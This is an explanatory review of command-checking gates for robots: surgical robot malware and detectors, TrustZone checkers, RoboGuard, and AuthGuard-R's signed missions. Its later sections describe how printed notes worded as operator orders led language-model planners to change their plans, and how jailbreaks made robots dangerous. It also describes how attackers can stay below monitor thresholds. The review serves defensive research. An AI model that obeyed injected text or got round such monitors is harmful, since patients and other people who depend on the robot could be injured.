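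Brendan Schulman, DJI's former policy head, publicly criticised the decision. He said there was substantial evidence that automatic geofencing had contributed to aviation safety, and he was most concerned about pilots who know little about airspace restrictions. DJI's argument does not really address this concern, because Remote ID helps the police find a pilot once the drone is in the air, and a pilot who doesn't know about a restriction has no reason to fear being caught.

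The dispute was sharper because, four days before the American announcement, a drone had hit a firefighting aircraft over the Palisades fire in Los Angeles and made a hole in its wing. The FAA had restricted flights in the area because of the fire. The drone's pilot, who had flown it more than 2 km and lost sight of it, later pleaded guilty. His lawyers said that he had relied on the DJI drone's geofencing and that it had failed.

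DJI had not yet removed its American blocks when the collision happened, so the collision is not evidence against warnings. If the lawyers were right, it shows a weakness of the old system. A manufacturer can store an airport's location in every drone it sells because the airport stays in the same place for decades, but a restriction around a wildfire may be only hours old, and a drone can enforce it only after receiving the new boundary.

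DJI's restrictions also depend on software that other people can alter. *DJI warnt vor einer Raubkopie seiner Drohnen-App, die Flugverbote aushebelt* (Seyfferth, 2026) reports that in October 2026 DJI warned of a pirated copy of its flight app that lets drones take off in prohibited zones and switches off their remote identification. If a pilot needs a pirated app to take off there, some blocks are evidently still in force. The app also weakens DJI's argument that Remote ID lets the authorities enforce the rules without blocks, because a pilot with the pirated app can avoid both.

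### Who should be able to refuse a flight

DJI had no legal authority over airspace when it blocked flights. A fire brigade could have the FAA's approval to fly near an airport and still need to unlock its drone through DJI, perhaps during an emergency. DJI's block would then be a false denial, because the FAA had permitted the flight. Governments may also be unwilling to give a foreign manufacturer this power. Popa (2026), in *The FCC wants to ban DJI drones it already approved*, reported that the US communications regulator proposed in August 2026 to ban some DJI drones it had previously approved. Officials who distrust DJI that much are unlikely to want it to decide which American drones can take off.

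A state has the authority that DJI lacked, and it knows about new restrictions first because it imposes them. But under India's original design, nearly every civilian flight depends on one platform, Digital Sky. If Digital Sky were available 99.5% of the time, it would be down for about 44 hours a year, and an operator without a permission already loaded would have to wait. That would be an annoyance for a wedding photographer, but India has also used drones to deliver Covid-19 vaccines, and a false denial there could do harm even though the drone is safely on the ground. A government could also misuse the platform, for example by refusing permission to journalists who want to film a protest.

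Leaving the decision to the pilot avoids both problems and makes use of local knowledge. For example, the pilot may know that the event that closed the airspace has ended. But it also removes the gate, so nothing else stops a pilot who misreads the map or ignores the warning from taking off.

The choice can vary by location. Near a runway, very few drone flights are legitimate and a collision could kill hundreds of people, so a hard block seems justified despite false denials, provided a public authority can lift it within minutes. Over open farmland, nearly every flight is harmless, and requiring a signed permission for each one would mostly cause delay. India's 2021 zones already divide the airspace in roughly this way, but it is up to the pilot to stay out of the red zones.

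## Checking commands on a compromised robot: a surgical arm and a small rover

A drone that checks its take-off permission relies on its flight computer to run the check and act on the result. An attacker who controls that computer can skip the check, or let it run and change the command afterwards. Two research projects, on a surgical robot and a small rover, tested what a gate can still do when an attacker may control the robot's software.

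### A command altered after the check

The Raven II is a research robot for remote surgery with two cable-driven arms. The surgeon moves controls at a console, and a Linux computer converts these movements into motor commands a thousand times a second. Interface boards pass the commands from the computer's USB ports to the motors. The surgeon holds down a foot pedal to release the brakes, and lifting the foot engages them again. Like the enabling switch on a factory robot, the pedal permits movement in general.

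The control software compares each motor command with fixed limits. If a command exceeds them, the software stops sending an "I'm alive" signal, and a separate safety controller puts the robot into emergency stop. Alemzadeh, Chen and colleagues (2016), in *Targeted Attacks on Teleoperated Surgical Robots*, bypassed this check without altering it. They assumed that the attacker had already broken into the control computer through the hospital's network. Their malware replaced the standard function that programs call to send data out of the computer. After the control software approved a command and called this function, the malware overwrote part of the command. The interface boards did not verify the commands they received.

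Security engineers call this a gap between time of check and time of use. The malware could also read the robot's state from the same data, so it waited until the pedal was down. It needed no administrator rights and added only 2.3 microseconds to each call. On the real robot, random changes to the commands made the arms jump, which in a few cases broke their cables.

### Predicting the next movement

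To catch such commands, Alemzadeh and colleagues built a mathematical model of the arm that predicts what each command would do before the motors receive it:

1. The detector intercepts the command and takes the current state of the motors and joints.
2. It solves the equations of motion to estimate their state one millisecond later.
3. It compares the predicted motor speed, motor acceleration and joint speed with thresholds learned from 600 runs without attacks.
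4. If all three are abnormal, it raises an alert. The robot can then hold its last safe position or go into emergency stop.

The aim, based on advice from surgeons, was to catch any command that would make the instrument's tip jump more than 1 mm within one or two milliseconds. That is a speed of 0.5 to 1 m/s.

The robot has one millisecond to read its sensors, calculate the next command and send it, and any check has to fit into the same millisecond. The prediction takes 0.011 milliseconds on average, or about 1% of the cycle, partly because the model covers only three of the arm's seven joints. These three largely determine where the tip is. The model leaves out the other four, which mainly turn the instrument, so the detector could miss a sudden twist.

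Over a whole movement, the model's average error for the joint that inserts the instrument was 1.3 mm, which is more than the jump the detector is supposed to catch. The detector can tolerate this because it needs only the predicted change over the next millisecond, but model errors can still cause false alarms.

The researchers simulated attacks on the surgeon's inputs and on the motor commands, and compared the model with the robot's existing checks:

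| Attack | Runs | Detector | Harmful runs detected | False alarms in harmless runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altered surgeon's inputs | 1,925 | Arm model | 89.8% | 12.4% |
| Altered surgeon's inputs | 1,925 | Existing checks | 53.3% | 7.7% |
| Altered motor commands | 1,361 | Arm model | 99.8% | 11.8% |
| Altered motor commands | 1,361 | Existing checks | 81.0% | 4.6% |

These rates imply that about 450 of the 1,361 attacks on motor commands were harmful and the model missed about one of them. It also raised about 110 false alarms in the other roughly 910 runs. Those runs were simulated attacks too, so the 11.8% false-alarm rate does not predict how often the gate would interrupt an ordinary operation.

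Alemzadeh and colleagues accurately describe their method as detection, but it also prevents the movement, because it recognises a malicious command after the command is created and before it reaches the motors. The existing checks often reacted only after the arm had jumped. A surgeon who took 0.3 seconds to lift a foot from the pedal would also react too late, after 300 commands had been sent.

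The prediction prevents the movement only if nothing can change the command afterwards. If the detector runs on the Linux computer, malware can change the command after the detector has checked it, just as it did after the original check. The researchers therefore recommend placing the detector as close to the motors as possible. On the Raven II, the last computing component before the motor controllers is a simple 8-bit chip on the interface board, which may be too slow for the equations, so they suggest a custom trusted hardware module instead. Later proposals for separate gates develop this idea.

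Even there, the model would check only whether a movement is abrupt, not whether the surgeon asked for it, so malware could guide the instrument slowly towards an artery without raising an alarm. A follow-up study, *Integrity Detection and Characterization of Malicious Injections in RAVEN II* (2026), therefore measures the smallest deviation of the instrument's tip that a monitor can detect at an alarm rate acceptable in surgery. This limit is more informative than an average detection rate because an attacker can choose deviations just below it. A surgeon watching the screen might notice the drift, but according to the study, a fully autonomous robot has nobody to catch what the monitor misses. One such robot, SRT-H, has already removed a gallbladder from a "lifelike patient" by itself.

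### Stopping in the middle of an operation

An emergency stop usually puts a factory robot into a safe state, but a surgical robot may stop with its instruments inside a patient. The stop can prevent the arm from tearing tissue, but the surgical team then has to free the instruments and finish the operation some other way, perhaps while a blood vessel is bleeding. Holding the arm in its last safe position is less disruptive if only one command was bad. If the malware keeps sending bad commands, the arm stays frozen and the surgeon still cannot operate.

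An attacker may also want the robot to stop. Alemzadeh and colleagues' malware could reload whenever the robot restarted and trigger another emergency stop, which would make the robot practically unusable. Earlier experiments on the Raven II had triggered its emergency stop with a single malicious packet. A more sensitive gate makes this sabotage easier because a smaller change to a command can trigger it. *Security Landscape for Robotics* (2019) warns that a mechanism able to halt a whole robot would be prone to problems once someone has compromised the robot.

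### A protected area on the processor

Hasan and Mohan (2023), in *You Can't Always Check What You Wanted*, put the checking code where malware in the main operating system cannot alter it. Their system, SCATE (selective checking and trusted execution), uses ARM TrustZone, a feature of many phone and embedded processors. TrustZone divides the processor's work into a "normal world", which runs Linux and ordinary programs, and a "secure world", a protected area that runs a small amount of trusted software and is known as a trusted execution environment. The hardware stops software in the normal world from accessing the secure world's memory. When an ordinary program needs a check, it makes a special call, and the processor switches to the secure world, runs the check and switches back.

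According to *SMARM+* (2026), the two worlds on a microcontroller with TrustZone share a processor core, and ordinary software can interrupt the secure world unless the secure world disables interrupts.

One of SCATE's test machines is a small rover that follows a line on the floor. Its designers write a table of the commands it may carry out in each state:

| Where the rover is | Permitted command |
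|---|---|
| On the line | Drive forward |
| Left of the line | Turn right |
| Right of the line | Turn left |

When the control program issues a command, the secure world determines the rover's position and blocks the command if it does not match the table. It also checks that each wheel's speed is within set limits. Without these checks, Hasan and Mohan's malicious code switched off a motor and stranded the rover halfway along its route.

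Unlike the Raven II's model, the table can reject a smooth movement in the wrong direction. The table is easy to write because the rover has one task and three possible positions. A robot that tidies kitchens would need a far larger table, and someone would have to decide in advance what is right in each row.

### Too slow to check everything

The rover's control program runs every 200 milliseconds and issues four commands to set the speed and direction of two motors. On the Raspberry Pi 3 that Hasan and Mohan used, switching to the secure world takes about 66 milliseconds. With all four commands checked, the program needs 261 milliseconds and misses its deadline. The rover would then be steering by out-of-date information, so the checks themselves could make it leave the line or crash.

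SCATE therefore checks only as many commands as time allows. If it always checked the same two, an attacker could falsify the other two, so it chooses at random in every cycle. Hasan and Mohan use game theory to calculate the probability of checking each command, assuming that the attacker knows these probabilities and responds by doing as much damage as possible. Designers can give important commands more weight.

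In one example, a program issues three commands and has time for two checks. SCATE checks the first and second commands in 25% of cycles, the second and third in 25%, and the first and third in 50%. It therefore checks the first and third commands 75% of the time each, and the second 50%. Even an attacker who knows these odds cannot tell which pair SCATE will check next.

Hasan and Mohan tested SCATE on four machines, with 1,000 trials on each and equal weights for all commands. They measured how much longer it took to detect an attack than with full checking. The table converts their results from control cycles into seconds:

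| Machine | Commands checked per cycle | Average extra delay | Extra delay at the 99th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rover | 2 of 4 | 0.2 s | 0.6 s |
| Drone flight controller | 2 of 5 | 0.4 s | 1.6 s |
| Robot arm | 2 of 4 | 0.75 s | 3.0 s |
| Syringe pump | 3 of 7 | 0.6 s | 2.4 s |

All four machines met their deadlines with SCATE but missed them with full checking. SCATE used 30% to 47% less processor time than full checking, though 1.5 to 3.2 times as much as no checking.

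A half-second delay may not matter to a rover that is drifting off a line. It matters more for the syringe pump, because the simulated attack injected more fluid than permitted, and a check cannot remove fluid that is already in the patient. For drones, Hasan and Mohan argue that inertia allows time to respond. They simulated attacks that switched off the propellers during ascent, at peak altitude and during descent, and the drone drifted in altitude but never crashed. Whether a drone avoids a crash depends on its height, because it would drop 12.6 m in free fall if the propellers stayed off for the full 1.6 seconds.

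The experiments also assume that the checker detects every malicious command it checks. The delays in the table therefore come only from skipped checks, and a real checker's mistakes would add to them.

### What random checks let through

According to its abstract, SCATE ensures that "only verified actuation commands are ever sent". The paper's discussion concedes that an attacker can still send false commands in place of the unchecked ones. If a gate checks each command independently with probability *p*, the chance that *n* harmful commands all pass is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>:

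| Share of commands checked | One harmful command passes | Two both pass | Five all pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 25% | 3.1% |
| 75% | 25% | 6.3% | 0.1% |
| 90% | 10% | 1% | 0.001% |

When a gate checks a random half of all commands, five harmful ones have about a 3% chance of all getting through, so random checking is good at revealing a persistent attack. But if the gate blocks only the commands it catches and lets the program carry on, there is a 97% chance that at least one of the five gets through. Even if the gate shuts the machine down at the first harmful command it catches, there is a 50% chance that one has already passed.

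SCATE does slightly better than this when several false commands fall within one cycle, because it always checks a fixed number of commands. On the rover, two harmful commands in the same cycle have a one in six chance of both escaping the check, instead of one in four, and three can never all escape it.

Whether one missed command matters depends on the machine. On the Raven II, small errors in the motor commands had no effect unless they continued for more than 64 milliseconds, because the controller kept correcting them. If an attack needs 64 harmful commands in a row, and the check recognises every harmful command it examines, then checking half of all commands at random gives the attack about a 1 in 18 billion billion chance of succeeding. If one command is enough, such as one that opens a gripper holding a heavy load, the chance is one in two. *What Breaks Embodied AI Security* (2026)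 notes that malicious actuator commands can cause a collision instantly, whereas filtering may reduce the effect of a bad sensor reading.

SCATE probably also has a more basic weakness. Linux sends the unchecked commands itself, so it must be able to reach the motors without going through the secure world. An attacker with full control of Linux could presumably send every command that way and never request a check. In Anderson's terms, TrustZone makes the checker tamper-proof, but the checker is not always invoked. As a possible improvement, Hasan and Mohan mention sending every command through the secure world while still checking only some.

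### Checking every cycle

The 66-millisecond delay is specific to Hasan and Mohan's combination of Linux and a separate secure operating system. On a simulated microcontroller without Linux, they measured 2 milliseconds. In *CyFence*, Longari, Pozone and colleagues (2025) used a real microcontroller and measured 8 microseconds to switch in one direction and 4 in the other, which is fast enough that there is little reason to skip checks.

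The test case is an anti-lock braking controller, which recalculates the braking force every 5 milliseconds to keep each wheel's slip near a target value. The secure world runs a check in every cycle. With a precomputed table, the check and both switches take 27 microseconds, or about 0.5% of the cycle.

Checking every cycle still did not prevent the first harmful commands from reaching the brakes. CyFence checks whether the slip is approaching its target as it should, within the bounds

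target ± e<sup>−*ωξt*</sup>

where *t* is time, and *ω* and *ξ* describe how quickly and smoothly the system settles. The permitted band narrows as time passes. If the slip leaves the band, a backup controller takes over. In a simulation of braking from 126 to 18 km/h, the car needed 62.9 m without an attack. When an attacker changed the target so that the wheels skidded, it needed 90.7 m. CyFence detected this attack after 0.18 seconds, or about 35 control cycles, and reduced the distance to 63.9 m.

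An attack that stays inside the bounds goes undetected, but Longari and colleagues argue that the brakes still work properly in that case. The attack that took longest to detect, at 0.88 seconds, would have added only 0.76 m to the braking distance even without CyFence. The check also relies on sensor readings sent over the car's network, so false readings could make its result wrong.

### Authentic execution

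SCATE compares a command with the robot's current state, but does not determine why the program issued it. Scopelliti, Pouyanrad and colleagues (2022), in *End-to-End Security for Distributed Event-Driven Enclave Applications on Heterogeneous TEEs*, propose a stronger guarantee called authentic execution. Under this guarantee, the machine produces a physical output only if real physical inputs have occurred that lead to that output when the program processes them as written.

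In their example, two moisture sensors in a field send readings to a program that shuts off the water supply if both detect flooding. The attacker controls the operating system on every computer and the network between them, and could try to dry out the crop by closing the tap. The design prevents this as follows:

1. Each part of the program runs in a protected area, and the owner uses attestation, as in *VulCAN*, to confirm that the right code is running there.
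2. Each connection between the parts has its own secret key and, as in SecOC, protection against replayed messages.
3. A protected driver program has exclusive control of the tap. It takes control when the device starts, before any other software can, and accepts commands only from the authorised program.

The tap closes only if the driver has received a command from the authorised program, which must have received authenticated reports of flooding from both sensors. No other software can access the tap, even after a restart. A similar design on the Raven II would defeat malware that alters commands on their way to the motors, because the altered commands would fail the driver's check. The interface board would have to perform that check a thousand times a second.

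The guarantee assumes that the processor and compiler work correctly, that the installer has connected the tap to the right pins, and that whoever runs the infrastructure keeps the driver's keys secret. It does not cover attackers who tamper with the hardware or extract secrets from side effects such as timing. If a programmer sets the flooding threshold too low, the tap will close on damp soil, and this output still counts as authentic because it follows from the code. The guarantee also does not protect against someone pouring water over each sensor, because the resulting inputs are physically real.

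Like message authentication in cars, authentic execution does not ensure that genuine commands arrive, so an attacker who blocks the network can keep the tap open during a real flood. On a surgical robot, authentic execution would stop an attacker from making the arm jump with a forged command, but the attacker could still freeze the arm by blocking genuine ones.

### Keeping control when Linux fails

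In *Ringmaster*, Habeeb and Chen (2026) address this problem by moving the time-critical part of the controller into the secure world. Their test drone has an autopilot that keeps it stable and a Raspberry Pi 4 that plans its route around obstacles. Without protection, any program on the Raspberry Pi could crash the drone by sending the autopilot a forced command to switch off the motors.

Habeeb and Chen put the route planner and the laser sensor that detects obstacles under the control of the secure world, and let only the secure world use the cable that connects to the autopilot. Linux cannot disable the timer that regularly returns the processor to the secure world. The planner still uses Linux for the network but does not wait for its replies. An attacker who stopped the planner on an unprotected drone also disabled obstacle avoidance, but Habeeb and Chen could not make the protected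 drone collide even by crashing Linux completely.

This increases the amount of code that has to be trusted. The secure operating system has about 28,000 lines, compared with nearly 40 million for Linux, and the planner has to be correct as well. Longari and colleagues argue against putting the whole controller in the protected area, because more code is harder to verify and every update gives attackers another way in. Their objection is strongest for controllers based on machine learning. For a short route planner, being able to keep flying after Linux crashes seems worth the extra code.

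Habeeb and Chen had difficulty finding machines in use that rely on a protected area to keep time-critical control running. Most machines with such an area appear to use it for cryptography or to verify software at start-up. Feng and colleagues recommend that a robot's safety-related stopping functions keep working even if someone compromises its main controller, as a hard-wired emergency stop already does.

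Even a protected planner can carry out malicious instructions. *UAV Resilience Against Stealthy Attacks* (Leavens, 2025) considers an attacker who has taken over both the ground station and part of the drone's software. This attacker can send commands that the communication protocol allows but that make the drone fail, so Leavens's design monitors commands before they reach the flight control software. In Habeeb and Chen's design, the Linux program that looks for stranded hikers can send the planner only high-level goals. If that program were hostile, it could still send the drone to the wrong valley, though it could not make the drone hit a tree.

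## Signed missions for robots planned by language models

When the planner is a large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, a robot's goal can change without anyone hacking its software. A user asks for medicine in ordinary words, and the model works out what to pick up and where to take it. The model can also read signs, documents and messages during the task, and any of them may contain text that looks like an order.

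### Text that changes a plan

*Security of Foundation-Model-Powered Embodied Agents* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2026), a survey of attacks and defences, points out that text gains "physical authority" once it enters a robot's control loop. An attacker may then be able to move the robot without tampering with its network, software or motor controllers.

In *Physical Prompt Injection against VLM Planners for Robotic Manipulation*, Samarakoon, Muthugala and colleagues (2026) measured how often a printed note has this effect. They photographed a table with fruit, vegetables and three coloured baskets, and asked three models that take both images and text to plan a sorting task. The correct plan always put a fruit in the blue basket, and a note on the table was meant to change that. In 1,800 trials per model, GPT-4o's plan followed the note 27.0% of the time, Gemini 2.5 Flash's 29.4% and Qwen3-VL-32B's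 5.0%. Notes worded like ordinary labels never worked, but those worded as system, operator or safety orders worked in most trials on GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The experiment collected plans without moving a robot arm, and all three models date from 2024 or 2025, so newer ones may follow such notes less often.

In 99.9% of the successful attacks, the model's written reasoning mentioned the note. The models had read the note correctly but wrongly treated it as authorised.

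Blanking out all text in the photograph stopped every attack, but it would also prevent a robot from reading text it needs, such as a medicine label. When instructed to ignore written orders, GPT-4o still followed 6.7% of them. When it instead reviewed its own plan in a separate call, it followed 4.1%. The reviewer saw the same photograph, including the note, so whatever misled the planner could mislead the reviewer too. To avoid this weakness, a check must determine what is permitted from a source the note cannot influence.

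### RoboGuard and safety rules

Researchers have also shown that jailbreaks, prompts that defeat a model's training to refuse harmful requests, can make robots behave dangerously, including commercial ones. Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots*, built a gate called RoboGuard to block the resulting plans. It works as follows:

1. Before the robot starts work, its designer writes general rules. The main experiments used three: respect privacy, do not harm anyone and avoid hazardous areas.
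2. As the robot moves around, it builds a map of the places it can reach and of the objects and people in them.
3. A second language model, which never receives the user's messages, reads the rules and the map and turns them into specific restrictions.
4. An ordinary program checks the planned actions against these restrictions in order. If the plan violates any of them, RoboGuard substitutes behaviour that complies.

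The restrictions are in linear temporal logic, a formal language with symbols for "always", "eventually" and "until". If someone is standing in region 1, for example, the second model might write

G(¬goto(region_1))

where G means "always" and ¬ means "not". The robot must then never drive to region 1.

Ravichandran and colleagues prove that step 4 enforces the restrictions whatever the planner proposes. They have no such proof for step 3, which depends on a language model interpreting the scene correctly. In some tests, the model had to recognise that a hammer can be a weapon. When they stopped the model from reasoning step by step, the share of successful attacks in one set of simulated environments rose from 4.3% to 12.8%.

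RoboGuard was tested in simulation on 70 harmful instructions, each in three environments. Under the most effective jailbreak, the unguarded robot complied in 92.3% of the 210 attempts (about 194), and RoboGuard reduced this to 2.3% (about five). An attacker who could see RoboGuard's internal state succeeded 5.2% of the time. The robot still completed all the harmless tasks. On a real wheeled robot, RoboGuard stopped all 35 jailbroken instructions, all of which had worked without it.

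One of those real runs also shows that RoboGuard depends on the robot's sensors. The planner had been told to find a person and drive into them. At first the map contained nobody, so RoboGuard had no restriction to enforce and let the robot explore. Once the person appeared on the map, RoboGuard blocked the approach. If the sensors had missed the person, RoboGuard would still have had no restriction to enforce.

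Tests by other groups have been less favourable. Yeke, Cai and colleagues (2026) found in *RoboJailBench* that RoboGuard cut the success rate of one type of attack from 81% to 31% on their own set of scenes. Another type succeeded 94% of the time with or without RoboGuard, and RoboGuard made no difference to that type on any of their six datasets. They noticed that words such as "boiling" or "violently" could be lost when RoboGuard translated an instruction into robot actions, which hid the danger. RoboGuard needs rules and a map for each scene. Yeke and colleagues supplied these as best they could, so a more careful installation might do better.

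*Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared six such gates in a household simulator. RoboGuard cut the share of attacks that ended in harm from 47.7% to 23.9%, but did not intervene in 82% of attacks. Interventions in the other 18% cannot alone explain a fall of 24 percentage points. Wang and colleagues attribute the fall to the replanning that follows a rejected plan, so they may not have counted every revised plan as an intervention. A stricter gate, RoboSafe, cut harm to 5.8% of attacks but also blocked 91% of harmless instructions.

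A gate based on safety rules has to determine what could be harmful in each new scene, and it will sometimes allow harmful actions or block safe ones. It also has no basis for blocking a harmless journey to the wrong place.

### A notice in a hospital corridor

Chepuri and Srivastava designed AuthGuard-R for such journeys. In their main example, a hospital worker asks a robot to carry medicine package P1 from Pharmacy Desk A to Nurse Station 101 before 14:30. On the way, the robot's camera captures a printed notice that Station 101 is closed and all packages should go to Station 103. The language model treats the notice as a new order and plans a route to Station 103. The route breaks no speed limit, avoids every obstacle and violates none of RoboGuard's three rules, but the patient at Station 101 may go without medicine.

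In AuthGuard-R, the language model may propose any action, but only a mission that the operator signed before the robot set off can authorise it. A program called the mission compiler turns the operator's request into a fixed set of fields, prompts the operator to clarify anything ambiguous, and shows them the result for confirmation. For example, "Bring the package to the office" is not ready to sign until it is clear which package and which office. The operator signs the fields, and the gate uses the original sentence only to explain the mission to people later.

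The mission has 13 fields. Some identify it, such as the issuer, the mission number and the version, and most of the others limit what the robot may do. One model may write program code and another plain text, so the planner's proposal has to be in a standard form before the gate can compare it with the mission. If a protected field is missing or unclear, the gate rejects the action. It must not fill in a likely value, for example by substituting the nearest package for an unknown one.

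The table applies the checks to the diverted delivery. The time, place and package come from Chepuri and Srivastava's example, but the speed limit and the condition on the robot's state are illustrative.

| Check | What the operator signed | Proposed trip to Station 103 |
|---|---|---|
| Robot | This delivery robot | Pass |
| Type of action | Drive, carry, deliver | Pass |
| Object | Package P1 | Pass |
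| Place | Desk A, public corridor, Station 101 | Fail |
| Numerical limits | At most 1 m/s | Pass |
| State of the robot | Deliver only after collecting P1 | Pass |
| Time | Before 14:30 | Pass |
| Freshness | Mission not completed or revoked | Pass |
| Source of the destination | Operator | Fail: camera |

The gate accepts an action only if it passes every check:

Auth(*M*, *a*, *s*, *t*) = *C*₁ ∧ *C*₂ ∧ … ∧ *C*<sub>m</sub>

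Here *M* is the mission, *a* the action, *s* the current state and *t* the time. Each *C* is one check, and ∧ means "and", so the gate allows the action only if every check passes. The model's explanations cannot change the result, because the gate only compares values.

The same rule makes false denials more likely. Suppose that each of ten checks wrongly fails for one permitted action in 200, independently of the others. The gate would reject 1 − 0.995¹⁰ ≈ 4.9% of permitted actions, and a mission of 20 permitted actions would have at least one false denial about 63% of the time. Checks that rely on the robot's estimate of its own position are more likely to fail wrongly than a comparison of a package number with a signed list, which should almost never go wrong.

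### Where each value came from

Each value that reaches the planner or the gate has a provenance label, which records where the value entered the system. The eight labels are operator, supervisor, trusted sensor, camera, audio, retrieved document, memory and model. The label does not indicate whether the value is true, so text on a genuine notice is still labelled as camera text.

The policy sets out which sources may change which fields. An authenticated operator can create or update ordinary mission fields, and a supervisor can approve exceptional actions. Trusted sensors can update the robot's position or report an obstacle. Text in camera images, speech, documents, memories and the model's own output can inform the plan, but they cannot change the destination, the object or the permission to record video. Chepuri and Srivastava attach labels to individual values because a single prompt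 can contain a signed mission, text from a sign and the model's guesses, and one trust score for the whole prompt would not distinguish between them.

In the hospital example, the gate would reject Station 103 even without the label, because the signed mission doesn't include it. The label matters more when a mission permits several values. If the operator had signed for delivery to either 101 or 103, intending to choose later, a forged notice could determine the destination, and either station would pass the comparison. Only a correct label would reveal that the destination came from the notice.

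Assigning the right label may be the hardest step to implement. In the experiments, the test software assigned the labels and did not rely on the model to report its sources. On a working robot, a language model mixes all its inputs before it writes "Station 103", and the output does not show which input that came from.

An action that passes the authorisation gate still has to pass a separate safety gate:

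Exec(*s*, *a*, *t*) = *G*<sub>A</sub>(*s*, *a*, *t*) ∧ *G*<sub>S</sub>(*s*, *a*)

Chepuri and Srivastava separate the authorisation decision, *G*<sub>A</sub>, from the safety decision, *G*<sub>S</sub>, so that one misled model cannot interpret both the mission and the rules that limit it. A system like RoboGuard could serve as the safety gate, but they have not yet tested that combination.

### The experiments

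The first experiment used no language model. Chepuri and Srivastava wrote seven legitimate actions and eleven unauthorised ones, all eleven chosen to be physically safe. The unauthorised actions included reusing an old mission, presenting one robot's mission to another and evading a required approval, though the breakdown by type accounts for only ten of the eleven. All eleven went through when there was no defence and when the safety gate was used alone. Using both gates blocked all eleven and let all seven legitimate actions through.

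The safety gate was bound to fail the test because the actions were chosen so that it would accept them. The score of seven out of seven on legitimate actions is also weak evidence of usefulness, since a gate that wrongly refused a third of such actions would still get that score about 6% of the time.

In the second experiment, two language models planned the missions: Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 and Alibaba's much more compliant Qwen2.5 7B. Each trial gave the model a signed task together with text from an untrusted source, such as a printed note or an audio transcript, that tried to change it. There were six kinds of change, with 20 trials of each per model. In half the trials the attack followed a fixed template, and in the other half a second model revised it after seeing the planner's response. The table counts the trials in which the planner proposed an unauthorised action:

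| Attempted change | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Different goal, such as another destination | 1 of 20 | 16 of 20 |
| Different object | 17 of 20 | 12 of 20 |
| Untrusted text treated as an order | 2 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| Area outside the mission | 0 of 20 | 18 of 20 |
| Excessive speed, force or other quantity | 3 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| Tool or sensor outside the mission | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
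| All trials | 23 of 120 | 86 of 120 |

Across 240 trials, the planners proposed 109 unauthorised actions, and AuthGuard-R rejected all of them. Chepuri and Srivastava did not credit the gate with the other 131 trials, in which the planner proposed no unauthorised action.

The difference between the planners is a good argument for an external check. If a company switched from the more resistant model to the other to save money, it would have nearly four times as many unauthorised proposals, but the gate's decisions would stay the same. Even the more resistant model had one major weakness, as it accepted a different object in 17 of 20 trials.

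But 109 rejections are weaker evidence than 109 independent tests would be, because the gate follows fixed rules. If it rejects one delivery to Station 103, it will reject the next ten for the same reason. The live trials tested only five kinds of violation, because neither planner ever tried to use a forbidden tool or sensor.

The experiments also tested only symbolic actions, such as an instruction to deliver P1 to Station 103. Chepuri and Srivastava have not yet run AuthGuard-R in a full simulator or on a robot, where plans last longer, motors send feedback and the planner has to revise its plan as conditions change. They also have not repeated the published robot jailbreaks at full scale or compared AuthGuard-R with RoboGuard, and their safety-only baseline was a simple pilot version. A real robot takes time to carry out an action, so the permission can lapse after the gate has approved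 it, a problem that *From LLM Plans to Authorized Motion* (2026) addresses for excavators.

### What the signature proves

The mathematical guarantee is narrow and strong. For any attacker with feasible computing power,

chance of a bypass ≤ chance of forging a signature + chance of finding a hash collision

The operator signs a mission's hash, a short value computed from the mission. The proof has two cases for any action the gate accepts. If the operator never signed the mission behind the action, the attacker must have forged a signature or found a hash collision, which is a pair of different missions with the same hash, and reused the signature from the other mission. Both are practically impossible with current methods. If the operator did sign the mission, the action must be within it, because the gate checks this before accepting the action.

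That last step assumes that the checking program has no bugs, which cryptography cannot establish. AuthGuard-R's core is about 1,800 lines of Python, small enough for people to review closely. The trusted base is much larger, since it also includes the mission compiler, the store of signing keys, the clock, the software that estimates the robot's position, the safety gate, the emergency controller and the list of completed missions. If a technician restores yesterday's backup of that list, a mission the robot finished this morning may become valid again.

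Like any gate, this one must be impossible to bypass. Chepuri and Srivastava therefore require it to be a mandatory part of the command path, so that if it crashes, the mission stops and the robot does not execute the model's output directly.

The proof does not cover perception. The gate can establish that the operator permitted package P1, but the robot still has to recognise P1. If it reads a printed label to do this, someone who swaps the labels on two packages can get the wrong medicine delivered under a valid mission. The software that converts proposals into standard form can cause similar errors. If it records two different movements as the same action, the gate may approve one and the robot may carry out the other.

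The mission itself can also be wrong. In the trials with Claude, the robot was supposed to return to its base only when a trusted sensor reported a low battery, but the mission left out that condition. AuthGuard-R therefore accepted an unwarranted return that the planner proposed. After Chepuri and Srivastava added the condition, the gate rejected the same action.

Such omissions are likely to be common outside the laboratory, because people rarely think to list everything they don't want. The mission compiler may use a language model to suggest the fields, so a model's misunderstanding can end up in the signed mission if the operator confirms it without reading closely. It helps that the operator sees the proposed mission before any notice in a corridor can influence it, but the mathematics doesn't ensure that the operator reads it.

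### When the notice is genuine

If Station 101 really is closed, a robot with AuthGuard-R would stop outside a locked door with medicine that somebody needs, while an unguarded robot would go to Station 103 and hand it to a nurse. A gate that cannot distinguish a helpful sign from a malicious one seems to lose much of the benefit of a planner that can read.

Language models do not yet reliably distinguish helpful signs from misleading ones. *If you're waiting for a sign... that might not be it!* (Chang, Xue and colleagues, 2026) tested agents built on seven models with both kinds of text in images. The agent using GPT-5 read the text well but often ignored it when planning. Those using Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet followed it more often, including when it was misleading. Adding one agent to extract the instructions from the image and another to judge whether to follow them preserved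 more than 95% of the helpful cues and cut the success of misleading ones to about 3%. That is a large improvement, but a hospital whose robots made thousands of deliveries past forged notices would still lose some packages.

AuthGuard-R lets the planner choose its own route within the permitted area and steer around obstacles. The operator can also sign alternatives in advance, such as either of two corridors or a substitute container. If Station 101 has closed, the operator can replace the mission with a newly signed version for Station 103. Chepuri and Srivastava want future tests to pair each forged change with an identical, properly signed one, so that a gate cannot score well by refusing every change.

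The number of approvals an action needs depends on its risk. Driving along a public corridor may need only one operator's approval, while entering a restricted area may need a supervisor's as well. Disabling a safety interlock or handling hazardous material may need approval from several members of a group, such as three out of five. Each approval applies to a particular action and mission version, so permission to enter one restricted room does not cover the others. The gate assigns the risk level from the type of action, so the planner cannot lower it by describing the action differently.

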